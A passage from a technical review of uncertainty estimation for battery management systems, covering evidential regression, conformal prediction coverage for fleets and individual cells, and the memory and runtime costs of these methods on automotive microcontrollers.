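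Defenders of the method mostly accept the mathematics and argue that a rough signal is enough. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of how people click on search results, uses evidential learning as a heuristic, with early stopping and an added reward for spread-out distributions to keep the uncertainty from collapsing. Meinert and colleagues concede that exact values matter less if high uncertainty only triggers a fallback such as human supervision. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only ranking inputs correctly by uncertainty.

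*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle physics study, proposes a repair that drops the penalty and ties two of the outputs together with $2\alpha = r\nu$, where $r$ is a constant. The data can then determine $\nu$ through $\alpha$, which sets how heavy the tails are. But the engineer still chooses $r$, and the epistemic standard deviation depends on that choice. For the distribution in the table, it is 1.3 points with $r = 1$ and 2.1 points with $r = 4$. The tails of the training errors also don't indicate how far a new battery is from the training data.

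### USFFNet from −20 °C to 40 °C

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end dual-domain attention fusion network with evidential uncertainty*, applied evidential regression to SOC. Their network, USFFNet, has 23,795 weights and processes voltage, current and temperature both as time series and as frequency spectra. They tested it on a public data set for an LG cell. Its average errors, in percentage points of SOC, were lower than those of the other networks at every temperature:

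| Temperature | USFFNet | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 °C | 2.2 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| −10 °C | 1.7 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 0 °C | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 °C | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 25 °C | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 40 °C | 0.9 | 3.5 | 15.0 |

The comparison probably overstates USFFNet's advantage, since other studies report average errors below 1 point for recurrent networks. Wu and colleagues also describe the result at −20 °C as a 68% improvement on the transformer, but the improvement calculated from the figures is 56%. The 68% matches the improvement on the LSTM.

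The paper does not report coverage or interval width at any temperature. It defines coverage, which it calls the "calibration score", but for the laboratory data it gives only one calibration error, 0.032, which is the gap between coverage and the stated level. If that level was 95%, the paper's example, coverage was either 91.8% or 98.2%. This average could hide poor coverage at −20 °C. The paper also describes no test at a temperature left out of the training data, so the results do not show how the uncertainty responds to cold that the network was not trained on.

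The description of the intervals raises further doubts. Wu and colleagues write that they limit the network's raw outputs to between 0 and 1 before converting them to positive values. If the software did this, the total standard deviation would stay above 96 percentage points of SOC, even with the usual addition of 1 to $\alpha$, so it presumably works differently. They also write that the intervals widened when they applied the network to different cells, but the plot they cite is captioned as coming from the original data set.

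Wu and colleagues also ran USFFNet for six months on a 1 MWh grid battery, where the average error was about 7 points. They report "calibration scores" of 0.087 to 0.093, which by their definition means the intervals contained about 9% of the true values. If the scores are calibration errors instead, the 95% intervals contained about 86% of the true values and missed almost three times as often as the stated 5%.

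Their most relevant claim is that high uncertainty identified 94% of errors above 5 points, which is the kind of warning that defenders of evidential learning have in mind. But the root-mean-square error was about 8.5 points, so if the errors followed a bell curve, more than half of all estimates would be off by more than 5 points. A warning that was always on would catch all of these errors, so without the rate of false alarms, the 94% is little evidence that the warning is useful.

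### Which outputs respond to an unfamiliar battery?

| Method | What it adds to the estimate | Response to unfamiliar readings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance network | A bell-shaped interval | May widen or narrow; training does not control it |
| Quantile regression | An interval of any shape | May widen or narrow; training does not control it |
| Evidential regression | An interval and an epistemic value | Often rises, but the amount is arbitrary |
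| Orthonormal certificates | A warning score | Rises if the features break their usual pattern |

A mean-variance network can widen its intervals on unfamiliar data by accident. When Meinert and colleagues trained one to estimate distances in photographs, its predicted standard deviation became better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images as training went on, but worse calibrated on the familiar ones. An engineer can't count on a battery network's intervals widening on unfamiliar data in the same way.

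Quantile regression with certificates is the most defensible of the four, because the quantiles give the interval for familiar batteries and the certificates indicate when not to trust it. An evidential network can give a similar warning, but engineers should treat its epistemic value as a score with a threshold, not as a variance in points of SOC. They need to test the threshold for either warning on conditions withheld from training, such as all the cold cells or all the aged cells, and count both missed errors and false alarms.

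Some faults would pass any such test because their readings look normal. If a 20 mV sensor offset makes an NMC cell look like an ordinary cell with 2 points more charge, all four methods give the same output as they would for that ordinary cell.

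## What does a conformal guarantee promise for an individual battery?

Conformal prediction measures an estimator's errors on batteries whose states are known, then uses those errors to set intervals that contain the true state at a guaranteed rate. It works with any estimator, even a poor one, and does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve. But the guaranteed rate is an average over many batteries that resemble the measured ones, so the intervals for one owner's battery may miss the true state almost every time even when the guarantee holds exactly.

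### From 99 errors to an interval

In split conformal prediction, the simplest version, the engineer holds some cells out of training for calibration. Suppose there are 99 of these cells, each with one measured SOH, and the target coverage is 90%. The engineer runs the trained estimator on all 99 and sorts the absolute errors. The 90th smallest error becomes the half-width of every future interval. If that error is 2.4 percentage points, a new cell with an estimated SOH of 84% gets an interval of 81.6% to 86.4%.

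For $n$ calibration errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the half-width $\hat{q}$ is the $k$-th smallest error, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P\bigl(\hat{y}-\hat{q} \le y \le \hat{y}+\hat{q}\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where the brackets round up to a whole number. The proof uses only symmetry. Add the new cell's unknown error to the 99, which makes 100. If the cells are exchangeable, meaning that one could reorder them without changing their joint probability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true value if the new error is among the 90 smallest, and the chance of that is 90%. The quality of the estimator plays no part in this argument. A worse estimator has larger errors and so gets wider intervals.

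A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration cells, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. With only eight cells, $k$ is 9 but there is no ninth error, so the only interval with a 90% guarantee is 0% to 100%. An engineer who worries only about overestimates can get a one-sided bound by sorting the signed errors instead.

The 90% coverage is an average over both possible sets of calibration cells and new cells. One set of 99 may happen to contain unusually small errors, so the true coverage varies between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 3 points if the cells are independent. The 90% also averages over temperatures, ages and individual cells, and the proof does not establish a coverage level for any particular temperature, age or cell.

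### Intervals that vary in width

The basic method gives every cell the same half-width, which is too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones. Conformalised quantile regression starts instead from a network that outputs a lower quantile $l$ and an upper quantile $u$. The score for each calibration cell is

$$s_i = \max(l_i - y_i,\; y_i - u_i)$$

The score is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the interval, counted as negative if the value lies inside. The engineer takes the $k$-th smallest score $c$ as before and changes every interval to $[l-c,\,u+c]$, which makes the intervals narrower if $c$ is negative.

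For example, a network may give 78% to 86% for an old cell and 93% to 95% for a young one. If $c$ is 0.7 points, widening each interval by $c$ on both sides gives 77.3–86.7% and 92.3–95.7%. The same proof applies because the scores are exchangeable if the cells are. A related method divides each error by the estimator's own standard deviation before sorting, which rescales all intervals by one factor. An ensemble or a mean-variance network can supply that standard deviation.

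Both methods depend on the estimator to widen its intervals in the right places. *SteelAgent* (2026), a study that estimates the strength of steel, tested conformalised quantile regression by withholding data in several ways. Coverage of the 90% intervals ranged from 91.0% down to 37.6%, and was lowest when a whole data source was withheld. Their average width varied only from 357 to 412 megapascals, so it barely reflected the loss of coverage.

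### Good coverage for the fleet, poor coverage for a cell

Liu (2026), in *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises*, measured the difference between average and individual coverage on 124 LFP cells aged under various fast-charging protocols. A simple linear model forecast each cell's SOH one cycle ahead, and split conformal prediction added 90% intervals. The forecast errors used for calibration came from individual cycles, about 810 per cell.

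Liu divided the cells in three ways, always keeping all cycles of a cell in the same subset. The first way was five random splits, which came closest to exchangeability. The second was the official split published with the data. The third used cells from 2017 for training and calibration and cells from 2018, which had different charging protocols, for testing.

| Split | Calibration cells | Test cells | Pooled coverage | Worst cell | Cells below 85% |
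|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (median of five) | 25 | 25 | 90.6% | 64.2% | 28% |
| Official | 21 | 83 | 87.5% | 1.4% | 35% |
| 2017 to 2018 | 42 | 40 | 79.9% | 0.1% | – |

On the random splits, more than a quarter of the cells had coverage below 85%, even though the intervals looked well calibrated from the pooled coverage alone. On the official split, the intervals for one cell contained the true value in only 2 of 148 cycles.

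This happens because a cell's errors are similar from one cycle to the next. The 25 calibration cells supply about 20,000 errors, and the rule for $k$ treats them as independent draws.

The drop from 2017 to 2018 has a different cause, probably the change of protocol. When Liu repeatedly reassigned cells at random to splits of the same size, pooled coverage mostly stayed between 85.0% and 94.0%, so 79.9% is unlikely to be chance. The evidence about individual cells is weaker on the random splits. In one of the five, the worst cell's shortfall could have been chance after allowing for the similarity of successive cycles.

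The misses may also have been small. The intervals had a half-width of only 0.19 percentage points of SOH, because the model's inputs included the capacity measured one cycle earlier, which is not available in a car. With intervals this narrow, an estimate that is always 0.3 points too high would have zero coverage, though a driver would not notice the error. The study is strong evidence that average coverage can hide failures on individual cells, but it gives little evidence of how much harm they would do. An estimator that works from ordinary driving data has larger errors, so when its intervals miss a cell, the estimate could be wrong by several points.

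### Giving similar batteries more weight

Liu tried to improve coverage for individual cells by giving more weight to calibration errors from similar batteries. The weight of calibration error $i$ for a test cell at cycle $k$ is a product of four factors:

$$w_i = e^{-(d_i^2-d_{min}^2)/2\sigma^2}\times 0.3^{\,b_i}\times c_i\times 0.999^{|k_i-k|}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance between the two cells' early-life features, recorded at about cycle 23, and $d_{min}$ is the distance to the nearest calibration cell. The term $b_i$ is 1 if the cells come from different batches and 0 otherwise. The factor $c_i$ stops cells with many cycles from dominating, and the last factor gives more weight to errors from a similar cycle number. An error from the nearest cell, but from another batch and about 700 cycles away, gets a weight of roughly $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ before applying $c_i$.

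The half-width is then the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \le t] \ge (1-\alpha)\Bigl(\sum_i w_i + 1\Bigr)$$

When all weights equal 1, this is the ordinary rule. If the total weight is below 9, no finite interval meets a 90% target, and the software should not give one. Liu set $\sigma$ so that the weights were equivalent to about five batteries, and did not let the weights depend on the errors.

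On the random splits, the weights raised coverage for the 10th-percentile cell, the one that a tenth of cells fall below, from 75.0% to 83.0%. That is about half the distance to 90%. The gain appeared in four of the five splits. Liu also tested three alternatives:

| Method | Pooled | 10th-percentile cell | Worst cell | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 90.6% | 75.0% | 64.2% | 0.19 |
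| Weighted | 90.9% | 83.0% | 69.4% | 0.21 |
| Same batch only | 89.9% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 0.22 |
| Gaussian process | 96.5% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 0.11 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | 95.3% | 86.3% | 83.1% | 0.39 |

Most of the gain is possible without all four factors. Calibrating only on cells from the same batch brought the 10th-percentile cell to 82.5%, and similarity alone brought it to 82.3%. But same-batch calibration did not help the worst cell, so a developer could improve the 10th-percentile result without helping the worst-served owner.

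Liu attributes the Gaussian process's high coverage to a standard deviation that was too large. Its optimiser failed to converge, and some settings were stuck at their upper limits. However, its half-width in the table is the smallest of the five. If that figure is correct, the high coverage came from smaller errors on these cells. In the 2018 test, its half-width grew to 4.5 points, 23 times that of the unweighted method, but it covered only 81.4%.

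In the 2018 test, the weights lowered pooled coverage from 79.9% to 57.5%. Concentrating them on a single battery lowered it further, to 51.0%. Cells that looked alike at cycle 23 did not have errors of similar size once the charging protocol changed, so the method discarded useful calibration data and relied on misleading data. Measured in absolute capacity instead of SOH, weighted coverage was 80.5%. Liu calls this a mild improvement on 79.9%, but the unweighted figure for absolute capacity is 81.0%, so the weights slightly lowered coverage there too.

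The hierarchical model had the best result in that test, with 99.4% coverage. It normally blends each batch's error variance with the overall variance, but it had no calibration cells from 2018, so it used the overall variance alone. Liu dismisses the result as an artefact because the intervals were four times as wide as the baseline's. But their half-width was only 0.8 points, and an owner would probably prefer them to intervals with a half-width of 0.2 points that miss the true value one time in five.

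Weighted intervals have a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't establish how well they work on a new battery. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a bound on the coverage lost when data are not exchangeable. The bound depends on each calibration error's share of the total weight and on how much that error's distribution differs from the new error's. Nobody can calculate this difference without true values from the new battery. In the 2018 test, the weights increased the coverage loss they were meant to reduce.

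### One score for each battery

An engineer who wants a promise about whole batteries can calibrate on whole batteries. Archambault (2026), in *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction*, did this for radiotherapy, where a network predicts the dose at thousands of points in each patient. The calibration used one score per patient instead of one per point. The same construction works for cells and cycles:

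$$S_b = \max_k\,\bigl|y_{b,k}-\hat{y}_{b,k}\bigr|$$

The score $S_b$ is the largest error the estimator makes over the life of cell $b$. With 99 cells, the half-width of every interval is the 90th smallest score. If a new cell is exchangeable with these 99, there is a 90% chance that all its intervals, from the first cycle to the last, contain the true value. The similarity of successive cycles no longer matters, because each cell contributes only one score.

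Such intervals are wide because each cell's score is its largest error, so a single bad cycle can determine it. Archambault found that using the maximum was conservative and got narrower intervals by using a quantile of each patient's errors instead. For a battery, the score could be the 90th percentile of its errors across cycles. The guarantee would then be a 90% chance that the intervals contain the true value for at least 90% of the new cell's cycles.

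This also shows how few cells are available. With the 25 calibration cells in Liu's random splits, $k$ is 24, so the second-largest score would set the half-width, and one more bad cell could change it a lot. The guarantee still allows the intervals to fail for one battery in ten, and it can't be used to identify which one. As Liu notes, no method can guarantee perfect coverage for every individual cell without further assumptions.

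### Calibration in one condition, use in another

If the new battery comes from a different population, its error no longer has an equal chance of every rank, and the proof fails at its first step. One remedy applies when only the inputs have changed. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* states the conditions: the distribution of the inputs may change, but the relation between the inputs and the true value must stay the same. Each calibration error then gets a weight

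$$w(x) = \frac{p_{new}(x)}{p_{old}(x)}$$

which is the ratio of how common its inputs are in the new conditions to how common they were in the old ones. The weighted rule above gives the half-width, with the new battery's own $w(x)$ in place of the 1. If the engineer knows the ratio exactly, the guarantee holds again.

Suppose 80% of the calibration errors come from warm drives and have a standard deviation of 1 point, while 20% come from cold drives and have a standard deviation of 3 points. The unweighted half-width for 90% coverage is 2.4 points, but a car with half its drives in the cold would get only 78% coverage. To match this car's mix of drives, cold errors should have a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ and warm errors a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. With a large calibration set, the half-width becomes 3.8 points and average coverage returns to 90%, although coverage is still only 80% on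 cold drives and nearly 100% on warm ones.

In practice, engineers have to estimate the ratio, which they can do by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives an input a 0.8 probability of being new, the odds are 4 to 1, so the input's weight is 4. Training the classifier requires readings from the new conditions but not the true SOC or SOH, which makes the method attractive for batteries.

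In *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Lab-to-Track Thermal Transfer in EV Motorsport Powertrains*, Kotla (2026) tested the method on recordings from an LFP cell. Kotla trained an ensemble of 20 random forests on a city driving profile at room temperature and evaluated it on a highway profile at 45 °C. Coverage of the nominal 95% intervals fell from 95.0% to 70.1%, and weighting raised it to 72.4%.

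The result illustrates the failure of the guarantee, but it says little about SOC or SOH. The forests estimated how much the cell's temperature changed at each step, and Kotla had no temperature measurements. A simple equation supplied the "true" values:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = I^2R - k\,(T-T_{amb})$$

where $C$ is the heat capacity, $R$ the resistance and $k$ the rate of heat loss to the surroundings at temperature $T_{amb}$. With the study's values of 0.10 milliohms and 5,000 joules per degree, a current of 4 A warms the cell by about 0.3 millionths of a degree per second. That heat capacity would suit several kilograms of battery. The initial 95.0% is also not a test, because it comes from the same errors that set the interval.

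The weights may have helped so little because the relation between inputs and target had changed. The inputs were current, voltage, power and the recent variation in power, but not the heat already stored in the cell, so the same inputs could correspond to a different change in temperature. No weighting of the inputs can correct that. Kotla suggests that the 20 °C difference in ambient temperature contributed, but that difference cancels out of the equation if each simulation started at the ambient temperature.

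A second warning signal also responded too weakly. Kotla flagged inputs on which the forests' predictions differed more than they did on 95% of the calibration data. This check flagged 9.3% of the highway data, although the intervals missed about 30% of the values. It flagged 58% and 66% of the data from two Formula 1 races, but those flags can't be checked because there are no true values for the races.

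Weighting can help when a car's mix of conditions changes, but only if those conditions appear in the calibration data. If temperature is an input and every calibration drive took place at 25 °C, the ratio for a drive at −10 °C is infinite, and there are no errors from cold drives to give more weight to. If the engineer leaves temperature out, the inputs overlap, but the relation between voltage and SOC is different in the cold.

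### Transfer to other batteries

Coverage fell most in tests on entirely different cells. Liu applied the intervals from the LFP cells to eight Oxford cells whose positive electrodes were made of mixed nickel, manganese and cobalt oxides. Coverage was 28.6%, and the similarity weights raised it only to 37.6%. Besides the difference in chemistry, capacity was measured every cycle for the LFP cells but only once every 100 drive cycles for the Oxford cells. The half-width of 0.08 points was based on errors over one cycle of ageing but had to cover changes over about a hundred.

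When Liu calibrated on other Oxford cells instead, pooled coverage was 93.3%, but coverage for the worst cell was 68.6%. As with the LFP cells, calibrating on cells from the same population restored average coverage but not coverage for every cell.

Liu also cites a study by Gül in which coverage fell from 90.3% to 22.1% when operating conditions changed and no SOH values from the new cells were available. Gül's remedy was to collect some of those values early in the new cells' lives. The two drops in coverage are not fully independent evidence, because both studies used Oxford cells.

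Domain adaptation, the feature matching described earlier, does not restore the guarantee either. Filgueira da Silva and colleagues calibrated their adapted network on ten held-out cells from each of three source batches. They conclude from 98.8% coverage on three target cells that conformal prediction "preserves its validity under domain shift". The proof of the guarantee does not support that conclusion, because all the calibration errors came from source cells.

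A shift between calibration and use can also raise coverage well above the target. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a small artificial example in which the noise grows with the input. The intervals were calibrated on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, then applied mostly to small ones. Coverage rose from 90.0% to 94.6% because these inputs were easier to predict, but the intervals were wider than necessary, with a half-width of 2.51 when 2.13 would have been enough. A shift towards harder cases would reduce coverage instead, and the guarantee gives no way to tell which will happen.

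SOH estimates can also be wrongly scaled when a model moves from the laboratory to the field. Nyachionjeka and Bayoumi (2026) warn in *Safe-Calibrated TCN–Transformer Transfer Learning for Reliable Battery SoH Estimation* that alignment during training does not reliably fix this. An engineer needs some measured values from the new batteries to set the scale of the estimates and the width of the intervals.

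Prediction intervals can keep their coverage when conditions change. Pregowska and Marynowicz (2026), in *Continuous ageing trajectory representations across heterogeneous battery datasets*, forecast when cells would reach 80% SOH and withheld whole groups of charging protocols from training. Their 90% intervals covered 90.3%, 91.0% and 95.5% of outcomes, depending on how much early data each forecast used. They calibrated each group's intervals on errors from outside that group. If those errors also came from unfamiliar protocols, the calibration data already included the kind of error that the test would produce. The resulting intervals were wide. For an SOH estimator, the same approach would mean calibrating on errors from cells in conditions excluded from training, not only on errors under familiar conditions.

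### Adapting to one battery over time

Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability and corrects the interval as true values arrive. It starts with a permitted miss rate $\alpha_1 = \alpha$. After each true value, it updates the rate for the next interval:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ is a step size that the engineer chooses. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and widens the next interval. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.005 and narrows the next interval slightly. The changes to $\alpha_t$ cancel when there are nine hits per miss.

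Of the methods in this section, only this one makes a promise about a single battery. Adding up the updates over $T$ true values gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| = \frac{|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|}{\gamma T} \le \frac{0.9+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

for a target of 0.1. The inequality holds because $\alpha_t$ cannot drift away. Once it reaches zero, the interval covers every possible value and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. At 1 the interval is empty and always misses. The battery can age, cool down or change owners, and the long-run miss rate still approaches 10%.

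However, the guarantee applies to the long-run miss rate, which takes many true values to establish. With a $\gamma$ of 0.05, the bound guarantees a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target after 380 true values. If a BMS could check its SOC estimate against a true value every second, that would take about six minutes.

A car provides reference values far less often. Used EV Battery Health's *EV battery calibration and balancing* (2026), a consumer guide, reports that the handbooks for the MG4 and BYD Dolphin recommend a full charge at least once a week, while Ford recommends one a month for its LFP Mustang Mach-E. If each full charge supplies one reference value, collecting 380 takes about seven years at one a week and 32 years at one a month. For SOH, with one capacity test a year, it would take 380 years. The actual miss rate may settle sooner, because the bound covers the worst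 case, but the method cannot respond to a cold week that ends before the next full charge.

A larger step size speeds up the response but makes the intervals erratic. Even with a $\gamma$ of 0.05, three misses in a row take $\alpha_t$ from 0.10 to −0.035, and the interval widens to 0% to 100%. At one full charge a week, $\alpha_t$ takes seven more weeks to climb back to zero. The long-run miss rate would be correct, but the controller would have no usable SOC interval during those weeks.

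The reference values are also a biased sample. Voltage usually rises steeply near a full charge, so the estimator may be accurate there even if it is badly wrong at 50%. The BMS can get thousands of reference values from each full charge by counting the charge backwards to earlier moments of the same session or the preceding drive. With the current-sensor offset from the first section, this adds an error of about 0.6 points per hour. Because these values all come from one or two journeys and have similar errors, they provide only as much evidence as a few independent checks.

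A BMS can't avoid the shortage by treating its own SOH value as the truth. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Battery health reporting fails independent validation across manufacturers*, studied 1,114 electric cars from five manufacturers over 375 days. Real capacities differed by 12% to 25% within every model, but the cars' own SOH values did not track these differences, with correlations as low as 0.10. An adaptive method that used such values would keep its intervals centred on the BMS's incorrect values and count those intervals as correct.

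Voltage is the exception because the BMS measures it continuously. In *Augmented Physics-Based Li-ion Battery Model via Adaptive Ensemble Sparse Learning*, Filgueira da Silva, Ozkan and colleagues (2025) put conformal intervals around the error of a voltage model and reported coverage of 96.9% and 97.4% for two versions. A BMS could check and adapt intervals like these every second. But an interval for voltage does not give an interval for SOC, especially in an LFP cell, whose voltage curve is flat.

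### Using scarce true values across a fleet

Rare reference values can still reveal that coverage has fallen. Suppose an engineer collects 20 independent reference values and raises an alarm if the 90% intervals missed five or more. A correctly calibrated estimator would trigger a false alarm 4% of the time, and one whose coverage had fallen to 70% would trigger the alarm 76% of the time. A single car that is fully charged once a week takes 20 weeks to provide 20 reference values for SOC. A fleet of 1,000 such cars provides enough in a day, but its average coverage can again look acceptable when some cars have much worse intervals.

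For SOH, the most practical option is to recalibrate on a random sample of cars from the fleet. If workshops measure the capacity of 99 cars each year, the 90th smallest error is the half-width of a valid 90% interval for another car drawn from the same fleet at that time. The sample reflects the fleet's actual ages, climates and charging habits, so the engineer doesn't need to model the shift. The official accuracy check described earlier measures up to 16 cars. If the manufacturer drew them at random, 16 would be enough for a 90% interval, with the largest error as its half-width. The manufacturer would have to repeat the measurements as the fleet aged, and take separate ones for any group that needed its own guarantee, such as taxis or cars in very cold regions.

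## What does uncertainty cost on a battery management microcontroller?

Uncertainty methods range from a stored conformal half-width, which takes four bytes of memory, to Monte Carlo dropout, which takes thirty times the computation of a point estimate. Whether a BMS can run the more demanding methods depends mainly on the size of the network. The battery networks that engineers have measured on automotive processors are small enough that they could run thirty times in a fifth of a second, while a recent transformer would need most of a second for one pass.

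### The processor and its deadlines

A BMS usually runs on a microcontroller, a small, cheap processor with its own limited memory. Flash memory keeps the program and the network's weights when the power is off. Working memory holds the readings and intermediate results during a computation. Crocioni, Gruosso and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of Neural Networks Automatically Mapped on Automotive-grade Microcontrollers*, used three automotive models from STMicroelectronics:

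| Microcontroller | Clock speed | Flash | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPC584B | 120 MHz | 2 MB | 192 kB |
| SPC58EC | 180 MHz | 4 MB | 512 kB |
| SPC58NH | 200 MHz | 10 MB | 1,024 kB |

The estimator shares this hardware with more urgent tasks. The BMS must check every cell's voltage and temperature at fixed times, so the software interrupts the estimator for these checks and resumes it afterwards. If the estimator gets 10% of the processor's time, a 0.7 s computation takes 7 s.

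The deadlines differ greatly between the three states. The BMS updates SOC and the power limits once per measurement interval, typically every one to five seconds. An SOC estimate can miss a one-second deadline and still be useful, because SOC changes by only 0.028 percentage points per second at a current that would empty the battery in an hour. If a network takes 21 s, its result is about 0.6 points out of date, and the BMS can correct that by counting the charge that has flowed since the readings.

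SOP allows less delay, because the limit must be ready whenever the driver brakes or accelerates. The formula from the first section takes only a few operations, so the BMS can recompute the limit in every interval from the latest SOC and resistance. A network that estimated SOP directly would itself have to finish within the one-second deadline.

SOH changes over months. *Embedded strategy for battery module states estimation using tiny machine learning models* (Giazitzis, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing it once after each charge, from the readings between 3.6 V and 3.9 V. An estimator then has hours to finish before the next charge.

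### What engineers have measured

Crocioni and colleagues estimated the capacity of laboratory cells from 20 samples of voltage, current, temperature and time. Their network, a convolutional layer followed by an LSTM, has 8,961 weights. It used 35.13 kB of flash and 2.25 kB of working memory on all three microcontrollers. One estimate took 6.34 ms on the slowest and 3.86 ms on the fastest.

The network gives only a point estimate, but its measured size and run time indicate how much memory and time an uncertainty estimate would need. An ensemble of five such networks would use 176 kB of flash, about 9% of the flash on the smallest chip, and take 32 ms to run. Thirty dropout passes would take 190 ms. For 12 cells in series, the ensemble would take 0.4 s and dropout 2.3 s, so only the ensemble would meet a one-second deadline, provided nothing else was using the processor.

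This network would benefit from an interval around each estimate. Its average error was 0.0434, which Crocioni and colleagues note is below an acceptable SOH error of 0.05. But if both figures are in the same units and the errors follow a bell curve, more than a third of the individual estimates would miss by more than 0.05.

*Enhancing Intelligent Battery Management on Automotive Microcontrollers Using LightGBM* (Alamin, Song and colleagues, Polytechnic University of Turin, 2025) compares a recurrent network with boosted decision trees on the 180 MHz microcontroller. In boosting, each new tree corrects the error left by the trees before it.

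| | Boosted trees | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Time per estimate | 0.403 ms | 4.656 ms |
| Flash | 2.71% (about 110 kB) | 0.21% (about 9 kB) |
| Working memory | 0.49% (2.5 kB) | 0.13% (0.7 kB) |
| Energy per estimate | 24 µJ | 279 µJ |
| Average error | 0.0188 | 0.0194 |

The trees were faster than the network but needed more memory. Their speed advantage grew with longer inputs. Increasing the input from 20 to 60 samples tripled the network's run time but lengthened the trees' by only 12%.

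Differences between the trees in a boosted ensemble do not measure uncertainty, because each tree supplies only part of the prediction. An interval would need a separate set of trees for each quantile. Three sets of the same size, for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, would use about 8% of the flash and run in about 1.2 ms, which is still faster than one pass of the recurrent network.

Some published latencies were not measured on a microcontroller. Giazitzis and colleagues report 0.391 ms for an SOC network and 1.607 ms for an SOH network, but they used a desktop graphics card and give the figures only to compare the models. They also cite another group's SOC network for flow batteries, which ran on an ESP32, a common low-cost microcontroller. That network occupied 97.8 kB and took 1.72 s per estimate. At that speed, a five-member ensemble would take about 8.6 s.

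### A budget for a large network

RoSIP-Batt is a transformer that estimates SOH and remaining life from a charging curve of 256 points. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Loss Balancing for Joint SOH and RUL Prediction of Lithium-Ion Batteries*, give it 432,700 weights, which take 1.73 MB in 32-bit form, and 277.1 million operations per estimate. (A table in the same paper lists 320,000 weights and 14.5 million operations, but the two transformer blocks they describe would alone contain about 397,000 weights.)

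Most of these operations come in pairs, a multiplication and an addition, so one pass needs about 139 million multiply-adds. A processor that completes 200 million of them per second takes

$$\frac{277.1 \times 10^6}{2 \times 200 \times 10^6} \approx 0.7\ \text{s}$$

The time then grows with the number of passes and the number of cells:

| | One cell | 12 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.7 s | 8 s | 1.2 min |
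| Five ensemble members | 3.5 s | 42 s | 5.8 min |
| 30 dropout passes | 21 s | 4.2 min | 35 min |

An SOC network of this size would meet a one-second deadline only if it ran a single pass for a single cell. For SOH, even a 35-minute computation fits between two charges. With only 10% of the processor's time, however, it would take almost six hours, and the BMS would have to stay active that long while the car is parked.

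The assumed speed of one multiply-add per clock cycle at 200 MHz is also optimistic for 32-bit weights. If the pooling layer in Crocioni and colleagues' network halves the sequence, as is usual, one estimate needs about 92,000 multiply-adds, and the 200 MHz chip performed only about 24 million per second. At that rate, RoSIP-Batt would take 5.8 s for one pass, 29 s for five and nearly three minutes for 30. A transformer would probably be faster than this, because its large matrix multiplications run more efficiently than an LSTM's many small steps.

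Chen and colleagues report a latency of 3.93 ms, but they measured it on one core of a server processor, which is about 176 times as fast as the assumed microcontroller. They also report a working memory of about 180 kB from profiling on a 480 MHz microcontroller. However, their conclusion lists profiling on automotive microcontrollers as future work, so the memory figure needs confirmation.

Some combinations won't fit in memory, however long they take to run. One 32-bit copy of RoSIP-Batt fills 87% of a 2 MB flash. Five copies take 8.7 MB, which only the largest of the three chips could hold. Dropout reuses one set of weights, so it adds running time but almost no memory. Ensemble members can run one after another in the same working memory, but the 180 kB this needs would nearly fill the smallest chip's 192 kB.

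An SOH estimator probably doesn't need this many weights. RoSIP-Batt's average errors ranged from 0.4 to 2.0 points across three data sets. An SOH network with 5,889 weights, which Giazitzis and colleagues tested on one cell, had an average error of 0.6 points. Because the data differ, these errors don't show which network is more accurate, but an engineer with a fixed budget should at least try five small networks before one large one.

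### Gaussian processes need memory for the variance

To give only the estimate, a Gaussian process needs its training inputs and one coefficient per training point. With three inputs, that is 16 bytes per point, or 48 kB for 3,000 points. The variance formula also needs a matrix with an entry for every pair of points, which takes $4N^2$ bytes in 32-bit form:

| Training points | Memory for the estimate | Memory for the variance matrix |
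|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 kB | 160 kB |
| 3,000 | 48 kB | 36 MB |

The matrix doesn't change after training, so it can stay in flash. A 2 MB flash with nothing else in it would hold the matrix for about 700 points. Because the matrix is symmetric, the software could store only half of it, but with 3,000 points that half is still 18 MB, too much for any of the three chips. Computing time is less of a problem. At 200 million multiply-adds per second, computing the variance takes about 0.2 ms with 200 points and 45 ms with 3,000.

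*State-of-Charge Estimation of Medium- and High-Voltage Batteries Using LSTM Neural Networks* (Carrera, Quiroz and colleagues, 2025) summarises work in which Ali and colleagues ran a Gaussian process for SOC on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller core, in battery-powered wireless sensors. The average error was about 2.0% to 2.5% in tests on three types of battery between 5 °C and 45 °C. The summary gives no memory use, latency or coverage, so it shows that a Gaussian process can run on such a chip but not whether its variance was practical to compute or correct.

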